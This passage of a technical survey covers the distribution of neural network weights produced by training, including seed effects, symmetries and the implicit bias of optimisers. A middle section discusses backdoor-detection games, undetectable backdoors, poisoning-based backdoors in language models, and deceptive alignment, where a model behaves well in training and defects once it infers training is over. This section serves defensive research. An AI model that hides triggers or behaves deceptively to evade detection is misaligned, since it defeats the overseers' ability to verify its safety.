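# What is known about the distribution of weights that training produces

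## From random seeds to trained weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights, starting from random numbers. Two training runs with the same data and settings but different random numbers produce different weights. The trained distribution is the probability distribution from which these results are drawn. Developers of large models usually draw from it only once, because a run is expensive, and everybody then uses that one set of weights. Some safety arguments nevertheless depend on what a typical draw is like. "Typical" can mean several things here, including the solution that training tends towards and statistical regularities in the weights.

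### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A network with one hidden layer takes a list of numbers x, for instance the pixels of an image, and computes

f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of further weights called biases, and σ is a simple function applied to each entry separately, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of W₁ holds the weights into one hidden neuron. Larger networks, including the transformers behind current language models, stack many such layers along with other components. θ stands for all the weights together, treated as a single point in a space with one dimension per weight.

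The loss L(θ) is a number that measures how badly the network with weights θ fits the training data, usually as an average of an error ℓₙ(θ) over the training examples. Gradient descent computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest and moves the weights a small step the other way. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent, estimates that direction from a small random batch of B examples at each step:

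θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (η/B) Σ ∇ℓₙ(θₜ), summed over the examples n in the batch

The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

A seed is the set of random bits that a training run uses. In practice, a programmer supplies one short number, and a generator expands it into as many random values as the run needs. The seed fixes the starting weights θ₀, which are small random numbers, and the order of the training examples. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) retrained Google's language model BERT 25 times, drawing the starting weights from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, with the tails cut off.

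### Training as a map

Once everything except the seed is fixed, training is a function T. A seed s goes in and final weights T(s) come out. If s is random, so is T(s), and its distribution is

μ(A) = probability that T(s) lies in A, for any region A of weight space

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines the trained distribution in this way and treats each run as one sample from it. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) makes the same assumption when comparing repeated runs of small language models.

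We can write μ exactly for a toy model with two weights, a and b, that predicts (a + b)x and is trained on one example, x = 1 with target 1. The loss is ½(a + b − 1)². Its derivatives with respect to a and b are equal, so gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step. Training therefore brings a + b to 1 and leaves a − b at its starting value. If a and b start as independent Gaussian draws, each with variance v, then μ is a Gaussian along the line a + b = 1, and a − b still has its initial variance of 2v.

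The same thing happens for any quadratic loss. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024) analyzes the loss ½θᵀHθ, where the matrix H describes its curvature. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps turns the initial weights θ₀ into exp(−Ht)θ₀ after time t. The initial values decay toward zero along directions of positive curvature but don't change along directions of zero curvature, so the distribution of trained weights keeps the randomness of the initialization in those directions.

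Belrose and Scherlis trained a tiny network, with 4,810 weights, to classify images of handwritten digits, and computed how a small shift in the starting weights changes the final ones. Training left the shift almost unchanged in about 3,000 directions, magnified it in roughly 500, and shrank it in roughly 750. So in this network, the trained distribution keeps the random variation in the starting weights along nearly two-thirds of its dimensions. Nobody has done the full computation for a large model.

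The distribution μ is defined only for a fixed architecture, training data, optimiser and settings. The settings include the learning rate at every step, the batch size, the length of the run, the recipe for drawing starting weights, and any rule for intervening when something goes wrong (one recent run, described below, skipped ten updates because the gradients were abnormally large). Changing any of these gives a different distribution, though the difference may not show up in the average. In a small curve-fitting task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training example whose removal moved the average prediction only modestly but sharply widened the spread between runs.

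### What varies between runs

The sources of randomness in a training run have overlapping effects. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained several hundred image generators and scored each by how closely the statistics of its images match those of real photographs. These generators have a third source of randomness besides starting weights and data order, because their loss adds fresh noise at every step. With all three varying, the score had a standard deviation of 0.438 across 25 runs. Varying the noise alone gave 0.336, the starting weights alone 0.294 and the data order alone 0.221. If the three acted independently, their variances would add and the combined standard deviation would be about 0.50, which is higher than the measured 0.438.

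Language models show something similar. For a model with 300 million weights, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in final loss of 0.0082 when both starting weights and data order vary, 0.0076 when only starting weights vary, and 0.0072 when only data order varies. Five runs per condition are too few to rank these, but varying either one alone evidently produces most of the spread. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) recombines the starting weights of ten seeds with the data orders of the same ten, and measures how well each network generalises after additional training. A seed's original score had almost no correlation with how its starting weights did with other data orders (−0.12), or with how its data order did with other starting weights (0.02). A seed's success therefore seems to depend on the particular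 combination of starting weights and data order, which fits the other results, although evidence from a single run per combination is suggestive at best.

Labels on released runs also need checking. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) examined the PolyPythias, a public collection of repeated language-model runs, and found that some models labeled as having different starting weights had trained from identical ones.

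Hardware also causes variation that the seed does not control. Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum can affect the result. In standard double precision, (1 + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while 1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums across thousands of parallel lanes and can combine the pieces in a different order from one run to the next. An ordinary processor, an Nvidia chip and an Apple chip also produce three different random sequences from the same seed, as Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B*.

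Very small differences between training runs can grow. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made two copies of a network, changed as little as one weight in one of them, and trained both on identical batches. When they made the change early in training, the copies reliably ended up in different low-loss regions. This sensitivity faded quickly as training went on. Weights can also diverge with little effect on performance. Dufour and colleagues retrained one image generator 24 times with every seed fixed, so the runs differed only in rounding. The final weights typically differed by 5–6% of their overall size, and in one run by 33%. The scores for the generated images had a standard deviation of 0.047, less than the variation between sets of images generated by the same network.

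Developers can remove this source of randomness. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese language model, describes training code that fixes the order of these sums with little loss of speed. Donaghy and colleagues went further and trained a model with 1.6 billion weights so that any machine can reproduce each step bit for bit. This run, the one that skipped ten updates, cost about five times as much as it would have with ordinary optimised code. Such code makes T an exact function of the seed. Otherwise, rounding is another random input, and μ has to include it.

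### Weights and functions

In the toy example, every point on the line a + b = 1 computes the same function, f(x) = x, so the distribution over weights is a Gaussian extending along the whole infinite line, while the distribution over functions is a single point. Different weights can also compute the same function in real networks. Much of this redundancy comes from symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the function unchanged.

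The best-known symmetry is reordering. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their biases and their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. In matrix form, a reordering with permutation matrix P replaces W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. A hidden layer of 512 neurons has 512! orderings, about 10¹¹⁶⁶. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives the count for a network with three such layers as 10³⁴⁹⁸.

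ReLU networks also have a rescaling symmetry. Doubling the weights and bias that enter a neuron doubles its output, and halving the weights that leave it cancels the change. Any positive factor works, so each neuron contributes a continuous family of equivalent settings. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues many other symmetries. In the attention layers of a transformer, for example, two matrices (the "query" and "key" weights) matter only through their product, so multiplying one by any invertible matrix has no effect if the other is adjusted to compensate.

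Other symmetries exist only at particular weights. If a ReLU neuron outputs zero on every input it can receive, its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the network's output. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) describes this as an accidental symmetry. Such cases make it hard to list every symmetry, but *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) proves that a region of weight space with positive volume has no symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling.

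All 512! orderings of a trained layer's neurons are equally probable. The layer's starting weights are independent draws from one distribution, so a reordered start is exactly as probable as the original, and gradient descent takes it to the same trained weights, reordered. The average of W₁ over seeds therefore has identical rows, so a network with averaged weights has 512 copies of one neuron and is useless. Some scales, however, are more probable than others, because rescaling a neuron's incoming weights by c divides their gradients by c, and the rescaled network trains along a different path.

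Distance in weight space is therefore a poor guide to difference in behaviour. Test scores can also mislead, because two networks can agree on ordinary inputs and disagree on others. Belrose and Scherlis saw this in their digit classifier. Shifting the final weights along directions that training had left unchanged barely altered predictions on test digits, but on images of pure noise it had about as much effect as shifting them in any other direction. In that network, at least, what remained of the random initial weights noticeably affected behaviour only on inputs far from the training data.

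### Three averages

A statement that networks from some source behave well "on average" can refer to three different averages.

The average over inputs describes one trained network. For the network trained from seed s, Sellam and colleagues write this average as L(s), its expected performance on a random test input, such as its test accuracy. The average over seeds, E[L(s)], describes a training set-up, and estimating it takes several runs. Sellam and colleagues call this the distinction between an artifact and the procedure that made it.

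A failure rate of 1%, averaged over both inputs and seeds, could mean that every network fails on 1% of inputs, or that 99% of networks never fail and the other 1% fail on every input. E[L(s)] is the same in both cases, but the difference matters to anyone deploying a single network.

Researchers mix these averages up. Error bars in image generation commonly come from drawing new images from one trained network. Dufour and colleagues found that retraining moved the score 3.2 times as much as redrawing did, a difference they could not have found by drawing more images from one network. The opposite mistake is to apply a result about the seed average to a single model. *MAGIC* (2025) points out that methods for tracing behaviour back to training data normally predict what a freshly retrained model would do on average, not what a specific existing model would have done had its data been different.

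The average over training set-ups lets the architecture, the data and the settings vary as well. It arises whenever someone tests a method on a large collection of downloaded models. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (Ma, Dayan and colleagues, 2026) notes that public repositories hold millions of models, in many widths and depths. The mix in such a collection depends on what people happened to upload, so a method's success on it may be weak evidence that the method will work on the next model drawn from any one set-up.

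### How anyone can know the distribution

Nobody has written down the trained distribution of a large model. There is no usable formula for T, and evaluating T at a single seed requires a full training run. For the 1.6-billion-weight model of Donaghy and colleagues, that run took 29.5 days on six eight-processor machines and produced one point in a 1.6-billion-dimensional space.

Researchers study the distribution of trained weights indirectly. One method is to prove theorems about simple cases, such as the quadratic loss above or networks whose hidden layers are infinitely wide. Ma and colleagues use the infinite-width theory, which describes the limiting distribution of a network's outputs at each training step. Under a particular rule for scaling the starting weights and learning rates with width, a network of width n departs from that limit by an amount of order 1/√n. A second method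 is to train the same set-up repeatedly and treat the runs as a sample. Larger networks need more computation per run, which limits the sample size. Each of the 25 BERT runs by Sellam and colleagues took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips, and BERT is small by current standards. The method that needs the least computation is to measure statistics of a single trained network, such as the sizes of its weight matrices. Such a statistic describes the distribution only if it hardly changes from seed to seed, and checking that requires more runs.

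## What a safety argument needs to assume about trained networks

The defender is whoever must show that a network is safe or detect that it is not. A defender might hope for a method that works for every possible setting of the weights, which would be a worst-case claim. A weaker, average-case claim is that the method works for most networks drawn from some distribution, such as the trained distribution of a particular set-up. The usefulness of an average-case claim depends on which networks the method gets wrong and where the deployed network came from.

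### The average-case argument

The argument from an average-case claim to trust in one network has three premises:

1. The defender's method fails on at most a fraction d of networks drawn from a distribution D.
2. The deployed network is a draw from D.
3. A failure probability of d is small enough, given the harm that a failure could do.

So, if the method clears the deployed network, people may trust it.

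Suppose that one training run in a thousand produces a network with a hidden trigger, meaning that it behaves well on almost all inputs but harmfully on a few rare ones. Suppose too that the defender's method judges every other network correctly but wrongly clears the ones with a trigger. The method succeeds for 99.9% of draws, so d is 0.001. Clearing every network without examining it would give the same results, so a network that the method clears still has a 0.1% chance of having a hidden trigger, the same as before it was tested.

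A second method might err on a random 0.1% of networks, whether or not they have a trigger. It has the same d, but when it clears a network, the chance of a trigger falls from one in a thousand to about one in a million. The failure rate alone therefore doesn't show whether passing the test is evidence that a network has no trigger. With the first method, the safety argument rests entirely on triggers being rare in D, which may be good enough if a failure means a clumsy translation, but probably isn't if a failure could mean a catastrophe.

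The second premise matters just as much. If somebody deliberately picks a network from the bad 0.1%, the method fails every time, however small d is. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a similar warning about inputs, saying that average-case safety arguments "do not provide high assurance" if an attacker can force a model into rare, unsafe states. It also notes that some proposed training methods would make a model honest in only a fraction 1 − ε of cases, and asks what could limit the damage in the rest. In automated AI research, for example, a single error could let a model copy itself out of its developer's control.

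Testing the first premise by trial would take a lot of computation. To show with 95% confidence that a method fails on fewer than 0.1% of draws, a defender needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. At the pace of Donaghy and colleagues' run, that would take more than 240 years. The defender would also have to know which of the 3,000 networks had hidden triggers, which is what the method is meant to detect. Support for a small d in large networks therefore has to come mostly from theory or from assumptions about what training produces.

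### The backdoor game

A backdoor is a change to a network that alters its behaviour only on certain trigger inputs. The Alignment Project's call for research proposals, *Information Theory and Cryptography*, warns that it may be impossible to detect a backdoor before the system receives a trigger input. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir built backdoors of this kind in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). According to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), no defender with realistic computing power can tell one of their backdoored networks from an ordinary one, even with access to all the weights.

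Christiano, Hilton and colleagues therefore gave the defender an easier task in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*. The defender receives a network and one input, and must decide whether that input is a trigger. Solving this task would be enough for a monitor that checks each input as it arrives.

They formalise the task as a game. To keep the mathematics simple, each function takes a string of n bits and answers 0 or 1. Both players know the class of permitted functions, which could be everything that a particular network architecture can compute. The game goes as follows:

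1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance draws the trigger x\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees x\* and chooses a backdoored function f\* from the class. It must disagree with f on x\*, and on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets f with a fresh random input or f\* with the trigger. Either way, the defender gets a full description of the function and can collect random examples of its answers.
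5. The defender accepts or rejects. The defender wins by accepting f or rejecting f\*.

A defender who guesses wins half the time, and can do better only because the trigger is random. An attacker who could choose the trigger would take two functions that agree almost everywhere, pick an input where they differ as the trigger, and call either function the original, so the defender would have no way to tell the original from the backdoored version.

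The order of moves also matters, as an example from the paper shows. Let the class contain every function that returns 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. If the attacker could see x\* before choosing f, they could choose the f that returns 1 on x\* and an f\* that returns 1 on some other random input. The defender would then see either f with a random input or f\* with x\*. In both cases, the input would look random and unrelated to the one where the function returns 1, so the defender could only guess. The attacker would have removed an exception that f already had. Requiring the attacker to choose f before seeing x\* rules this out.

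### When the defender can win

Whether defence is possible depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs with 0s and 1s, some function in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension, V, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

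For example, threshold functions on the number line output 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. They can give a single point either label, but they can't label the left of two points 1 and the right one 0, so their VC dimension is 1. ARC notes that the VC dimension of neural networks is similar to their number of weights.

Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can win with high probability if ε is small compared with 1/V, and otherwise cannot. Some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − 15Vε against every attacker, and no strategy can guarantee more than 1 − (V − 1)ε/2. Where either formula gives less than one half, the bound is one half. If V is a billion and ε is one in a trillion, the best guarantee is between 98.5% and 99.95%. With the same V and ε slightly above one in a billion, the defender can guarantee only a 50% chance of winning.

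The upper limit comes from a simple attack. The attacker takes V inputs that the class shatters, gives V − 1 of them probability ε each, and puts the remaining probability on the last one. The attacker labels the V − 1 inputs at random and plants the backdoor by flipping the label of whichever one is the trigger. A random labelling with one label flipped is still random, so a defender given any of those inputs can only guess.

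The winning defence combines distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers, with voting. Given a suspect function and an input, the defender

- collects the function's answers on about 1/(5ε) random inputs,
- uses only those answers to predict what the function should say on the given input,
- repeats this many times with fresh random inputs, and
- rejects if most of the predictions differ from the function's actual answer.

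The sample must be small enough that it probably misses every input where f and f\* disagree, but large enough to predict f well. With 1/(5ε) examples, the chance of including such an input is at most about 1/5, and voting makes that risk negligible. With n examples, the best known prediction method has an error rate of at most V/(n + 1). Both conditions can hold only if ε is well below 1/V. In that case, the predictions mostly match the original function f, so a backdoored answer usually differs from the prediction.

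This result holds for every original function in the class, so it needs no assumption about what training produces, but its prediction method takes exponential time. A fast defence exists for any class that a fast algorithm can learn from examples. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, however, no polynomial-time defence can reliably beat guessing when the class includes all polynomial-size circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks.

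### Weaker attackers

Preventing the attacker from choosing the original function f helps the defender. The full version of *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) includes a variant in which f is drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The attacker still chooses the backdoored function, so the variant is average-case over the original function and worst-case over the backdoored one.

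The defence in this variant works by blurring the suspect function f′. The defender draws a function h with probability proportional to

P(h) · exp(−m · |h − f′|)

and rejects if h and f′ disagree on the given input. P is a distribution over functions that the defender starts from, |h − f′| is the fraction of inputs on which the two functions disagree, and m controls how close h stays to f′. If f also comes from P, and m = 1/ε, the paper's lemmas bound the defender's average failure rate by about 7.4εH. Here H is the entropy (the unpredictability, on a natural-log scale) of the answers that functions drawn from P give on 1/ε random inputs.

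If P in this bound is the distribution of functions that training produces, H is small when separate runs mostly agree, and the defence then works well. But the defender has to know P and draw functions from it, which nobody can do for a large model. One proposed approximation to the draw is to add random noise to the suspect network's weights.

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) make an assumption about the task instead. They show how to remove backdoors without detecting them, provided that the correct answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, roughly one described mostly by a few large terms of its Fourier expansion. It is unclear whether the tasks of a large language model satisfy anything like this.

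Another restriction is on how the attacker inserts the backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can only add labelled examples to the training data. These attackers rely on training to teach the network which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule, so no attacker can use this method to plant a rule that is too hard to learn.

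Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In the easy version, an input was a trigger if the number at one secret position in a list of 16 was large. After training with 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models told triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85–93%. In the hard version, the secret was a list of 16 random multipliers. The backdoored models and the reconstructions both stayed at about 50%, which is chance, although the backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples.

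The theorem assumes that the defender already has examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers. In a further experiment, Kaneko's defender found likely triggers by searching the backdoored model itself. This took almost no extra work when a trigger consisted of one or two particular strings, but with ten strings most attempts did not succeed within 10,000 examples. The result also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly. And if a harmful behaviour arises in training without anybody planting it, there may be no known triggers to learn from.

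### Training as the attacker

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as a model of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can behave uncooperatively later. In the analogy, f is a fully cooperative model, f\* is a deceptive one, and the trigger is an input with cues that training is over. Nobody plants the deceptive behaviour, so the attacker corresponds to training itself. According to ARC, this is difficult to model because an unconstrained attacker always wins, but any particular constraint may be unrealistic.

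ARC does think the condition on ε is reasonable. If a deceptive model departed from cooperative behaviour on more than about 1/V of the training inputs, ordinary training would often encounter those inputs and correct the behaviour. This argument assumes that the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of weights.

The assumption that the trigger is random is harder to justify. A deceptive model would misbehave on inputs from which it inferred that it was no longer in training, and there is no reason to expect those inputs to be a random sample. Distillation works in the game because small samples usually miss a random trigger. It also trains new models from scratch, and Christiano and colleagues point out that these might turn out deceptive too, because a similar learning process produced the original deceptive model. ARC also worries that other methods that favour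 "normal" functions might favour deceptive strategies, since such strategies might be quite general.

The cryptographic result is also an imperfect guide. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their construction, which relies on deliberately scrambling a program. They find it much more plausible that trained networks are obscure in a looser sense, since researchers still struggle to reverse-engineer them. But a developer can watch all of training, whereas the defender in the game sees only the finished function. The attacker's construction depends on a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily find the trigger. Records of training might help in a similar way.

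Christiano and colleagues have more hope for defences that examine how a function computes its answer. They give an example for decision trees, which test one input bit at a time until they reach a leaf with an answer. When all inputs are equally likely, a leaf that takes k tests to reach covers a fraction 1/2ᵏ of them. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must involve a deep leaf, and in a tree with few leaves a random input seldom reaches one. The defender can therefore reject any input that reaches a very deep leaf, without collecting any examples.

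Neural networks have no comparable defence, and looking for unusual internal activity may not reveal a trigger. Thomas Read found two logical formulas that disagree on only one input out of 2ⁿ. When the input to the backdoored formula is random, every gate receives each possible combination of its own inputs at least one time in eight, so no combination looks suspicious. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the exception, but somebody has to know which form to use.

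### Six assumptions that would help a defender

In the game, the attacker chooses even the original function. ARC explains this as a precaution, because it may not be possible to assume much about what a well-behaved model is like. Knowledge of the trained distribution could justify assuming more. A defender-favourable assumption is one that would make the defender's task easier if it were true. Six of them are natural candidates:

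1. Separate runs agree even on unusual inputs. A defender could then train a second network and treat any disagreement as a warning, and the entropy H in the bound above would be small. AISI notes that runs with identical architectures can reach qualitatively different solutions, with some networks memorising and others generalising, and it raises the possibility that only some develop deceptive tendencies. Agreement would not prove safety either. If every run learned the same harmful response, comparing runs would reveal nothing.

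2. Separate runs share a mechanism. What researchers learned by taking one network apart would then apply to the next, and a network that reached its answers by an unusual route would be easier to spot. Read's formulas show that agreement on outputs isn't enough to establish this, since they agree on nearly every input but have very different structures.

3. Exceptions that the training data does not require are rare. A backdoored function behaves normally apart from a few exceptions. If training favours simple functions, it might seldom add exceptions that do nothing to fit the data. But deceptive behaviour could also follow from a general strategy that fits the data well, in which case a preference for simplicity might not prevent it.

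4. Weights are random apart from structure that a defender can identify. A researcher at ARC sets out the underlying idea, the no-coincidence principle, in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*: whenever a system behaves in a way that simple estimates would make very unlikely, there is a structural reason. Once a defender had accounted for the structure, the weights would look like a typical draw from some distribution, and average-case methods would apply. This idea also motivates the "matching sampling principle" of ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), a conjecture about estimating a network's average output from its weights. The ARC researcher concedes that the group does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding such structure and using it.

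5. The defender knows a clean reference, meaning the distribution of untampered networks against which to compare a suspect one. Detectors that look only at a network's weights need this, because weights can look abnormal only relative to some idea of normal. A clean reference helps against tampering. It is less useful against hidden triggers that ordinary training produces, because the reference would contain them too.

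6. The deployed network is a representative draw. This is the second premise of the average-case argument, with the trained distribution as D. Tampering breaks it, and so can ordinary development, for example when a developer trains several networks and releases the one with the best score.

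## The solution that gradient descent approaches

A defender's task would be easier if training led to the same solution from every seed. For the simplest classifiers it does, at least in the limit of very long training. Many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, yet gradient descent ends up with weights pointing in one particular direction. An optimiser's tendency to reach one solution among many that fit the training data equally well is called its implicit bias. (Architectures can also favour some functions over others, which is a separate effect and the subject of the next section.)

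Gradient descent has an implicit bias even in the earlier toy model with two weights. It stops at the solution nearest to its starting point, so the seed determines where training ends. But the usual losses for classification have no minimum where training could stop.

### The maximum-margin theorem

Logistic regression computes a weighted sum w · x and predicts the label +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. Its loss on an example x with label y is log(1 + exp(−y w · x)). Suppose the training data is separable, meaning that some w classifies every example correctly. Doubling that w lowers the loss, so the loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. However large the weights become, the predictions depend only on the direction of w.

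Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after t steps of gradient descent

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest vector w for which y w · x is at least 1 on every training example. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset, and otherwise grows no faster than log log t. The direction of w(t) therefore converges to that of ŵ. This vector is called the maximum-margin separator because its decision boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. The theorem holds for any starting weights and any sufficiently small learning rate.

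Because the loss falls off exponentially, each example's contribution to the gradient is roughly proportional to exp(−y w · x). As the weights grow, almost all of the gradient comes from the examples nearest the boundary, and the weights become a combination of those examples. The sum of the updates keeps growing while the starting weights stay fixed, so the starting weights' share of the total shrinks towards zero.

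The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, but the error in the direction of the weights falls only in proportion to 1/log t. Halving that error therefore means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues saw a similarly slow change in an image classifier, which their theorem does not cover. Between 50 and 4,000 passes through the data, long after the classifier had fitted nearly all the training images, its error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Its held-out loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, as one would expect when growing weights make the remaining wrong predictions more confident.

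### One training point, two optimisers

If a classifier with two weights and no bias term has a single training point, (1, 2), labelled positive, the gradient is always a multiple of (1, 2). Gradient descent from zero therefore moves along (1, 2), which is the maximum-margin direction.

Sign descent uses only the sign of each component of the gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. Both components have the same sign here, so from zero it moves along (1, 1). Gradient descent and sign descent both classify the training point correctly and drive the loss to zero. On the unseen input (3, −2), gradient descent's direction (1, 2) gives 3 − 4 = −1, while sign descent's direction (1, 1) gives 3 − 2 = 1. The two classifiers therefore give this input opposite labels, and the training data provides no reason to prefer either one.

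The methods all maximise a margin, but they measure the size of the weights differently. When the Euclidean length is fixed at 1, the direction (1, 2) gives the training point a score of 2.24 and (1, 1) gives it 2.12. When the largest weight is fixed at 1 (the max-norm), (1, 2) gives it 2.5 and (1, 1) gives it 3.

In the same example, the starting weights can matter for a long time. If gradient descent begins at (1, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1, it classifies the training point correctly from the beginning. The theorem guarantees that it will eventually label (3, −2) negative, but this takes about 18 million steps. With starting weights as small as BERT's, the point would get its final label within a few steps. So whether the seed still affects the labels depends on the size of the starting weights and the length of training, which the theorem doesn't specify.

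### Adam and Muon

Developers seldom train large models with plain gradient descent. Adam, the most common alternative, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient, m, and squared gradient, v, and changes the weight in proportion to m/(√v + ε). The small constant ε prevents division by zero. When the gradient changes slowly and ε is negligible, the ratio is close to +1 or −1, so Adam behaves like sign descent. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that, without ε, Adam converges to the maximum margin in the max-norm.

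Real implementations keep ε, and an earlier theorem showed that any positive ε eventually brings Adam to the Euclidean maximum-margin direction instead. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) shows how Adam can approach the max-norm solution first and the Euclidean one much later. As training proceeds, the gradients shrink until ε dominates the denominator, and Adam's steps become proportional to the gradient. By then the weights are large and nearly optimal in the max-norm, so changing their direction takes far longer. If the learning rate decays as 1/√t, the change in the steps happens after a time of order (log 1/ε)², but the classifier approaches the Euclidean solution only after a time that grows as a power of 1/ε. In experiments on eight synthetic datasets, about 83% of the gap between the two solutions remained after Adam's steps had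 become almost proportional to the gradient.

With a small enough ε, a classifier trained with Adam from zero weights under these conditions would label (3, −2) positive for a very long time and then switch to negative, with no change in training accuracy. The popular library PyTorch sets ε to 10⁻⁸ by default, so the max-norm result probably better describes a run of ordinary length.

Batch size can also affect which solution training approaches. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam without ε converges to the Euclidean solution if it processes one example at a time, and to the max-norm solution if it processes the whole dataset at each step. Signum, which is sign descent with a running average, reaches the max-norm solution at every batch size. For AdaGrad, an older relative of Adam, Soudry and colleagues cite a proof that the final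 direction can depend on the starting weights and the learning rate, so the seed can affect the solution even in the limit.

Muon is a newer optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole. A matrix stretches different directions by different factors, called its singular values, and an idealised Muon step replaces every non-zero singular value of the gradient with 1. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) proves that these steps lead to the maximum margin when the size of a matrix is measured by its largest singular value, known as the spectral norm. If the only training example is the matrix diag(2, 1), gradient descent moves towards diag(2, 1) and idealised Muon moves towards the identity matrix.

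The software version of Muon only approximates this step. It divides the gradient by its size plus a constant ε, then applies a polynomial a fixed number of times. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu prove in *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) that with these changes Muon converges to the same solution as gradient descent. Once the gradient is much smaller than ε, dividing by its size plus ε is nearly the same as dividing by ε. The polynomial is also almost linear near zero, so the step is approximately a multiple of the gradient. Without ε, applying the polynomial a fixed number of times can lead to a direction that is optimal in neither sense.

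This theorem also describes a very distant limit. With the default settings (five polynomial steps and an ε of 10⁻⁷) and training examples of length 1, it requires a learning rate below 10⁻⁹ for the logistic loss, many orders of magnitude smaller than practitioners use. This condition is only sufficient, so the result may also hold at larger learning rates, but a run that stops while its gradients are much larger than 10⁻⁷ has not reached the regime that the proof relies on. A defender who wants to apply a maximum-margin theorem to Adam or Muon therefore has to know the exact implementation and how far training went.

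### Deep networks

The theory extends to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by cᴸ for some fixed L. A ReLU network without bias terms is homogeneous, and L is its number of layers. As in logistic regression, only the direction of the weights affects the predicted label.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied such networks under two further assumptions. The loss must fall off exponentially, as the usual classification losses do, and at some point in training it must be low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the margin never decreases, and any direction that the weights settle into is a stationary point of this problem:

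minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yₙ f(xₙ; θ) ≥ 1 for every training example n

Ji and Telgarsky then proved in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (2020) that the weights settle into a direction. For ReLU networks, both results apply to gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

At a stationary point, no small change to the weights reduces their norm to first order while still meeting the constraints. In logistic regression, only the best solution satisfies this condition for a minimum. A deep network's constraints are not convex, so a point can satisfy it without being the best solution or even the best in its neighbourhood.

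Deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation function, are an intermediate case. *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2018) proved that, with the logistic loss, the function the network computes converges to the same maximum-margin separator as in logistic regression. Each weight matrix, divided by its size, approaches a matrix with a single non-zero singular value, and neighbouring layers line up with each other. Hidden layers can line up along any direction, so different seeds can produce different weights even though the function is the same in the limit.

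With ReLU, the functions can differ as well. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro proved in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) that for some datasets, gradient flow on a two-layer ReLU network with random starting weights has a positive probability of ending at a stationary point that is not even locally optimal.

This can happen in a network with two hidden neurons, positive outgoing weights and no biases, trained to give positive outputs on (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼). For some seeds, each neuron initially responds to a different example, and training turns it towards that example. For others, one neuron responds to both examples and the other to neither. The neuron that responds to neither receives no gradient and never changes, while the other turns towards (0, 1), the direction midway between the two examples.

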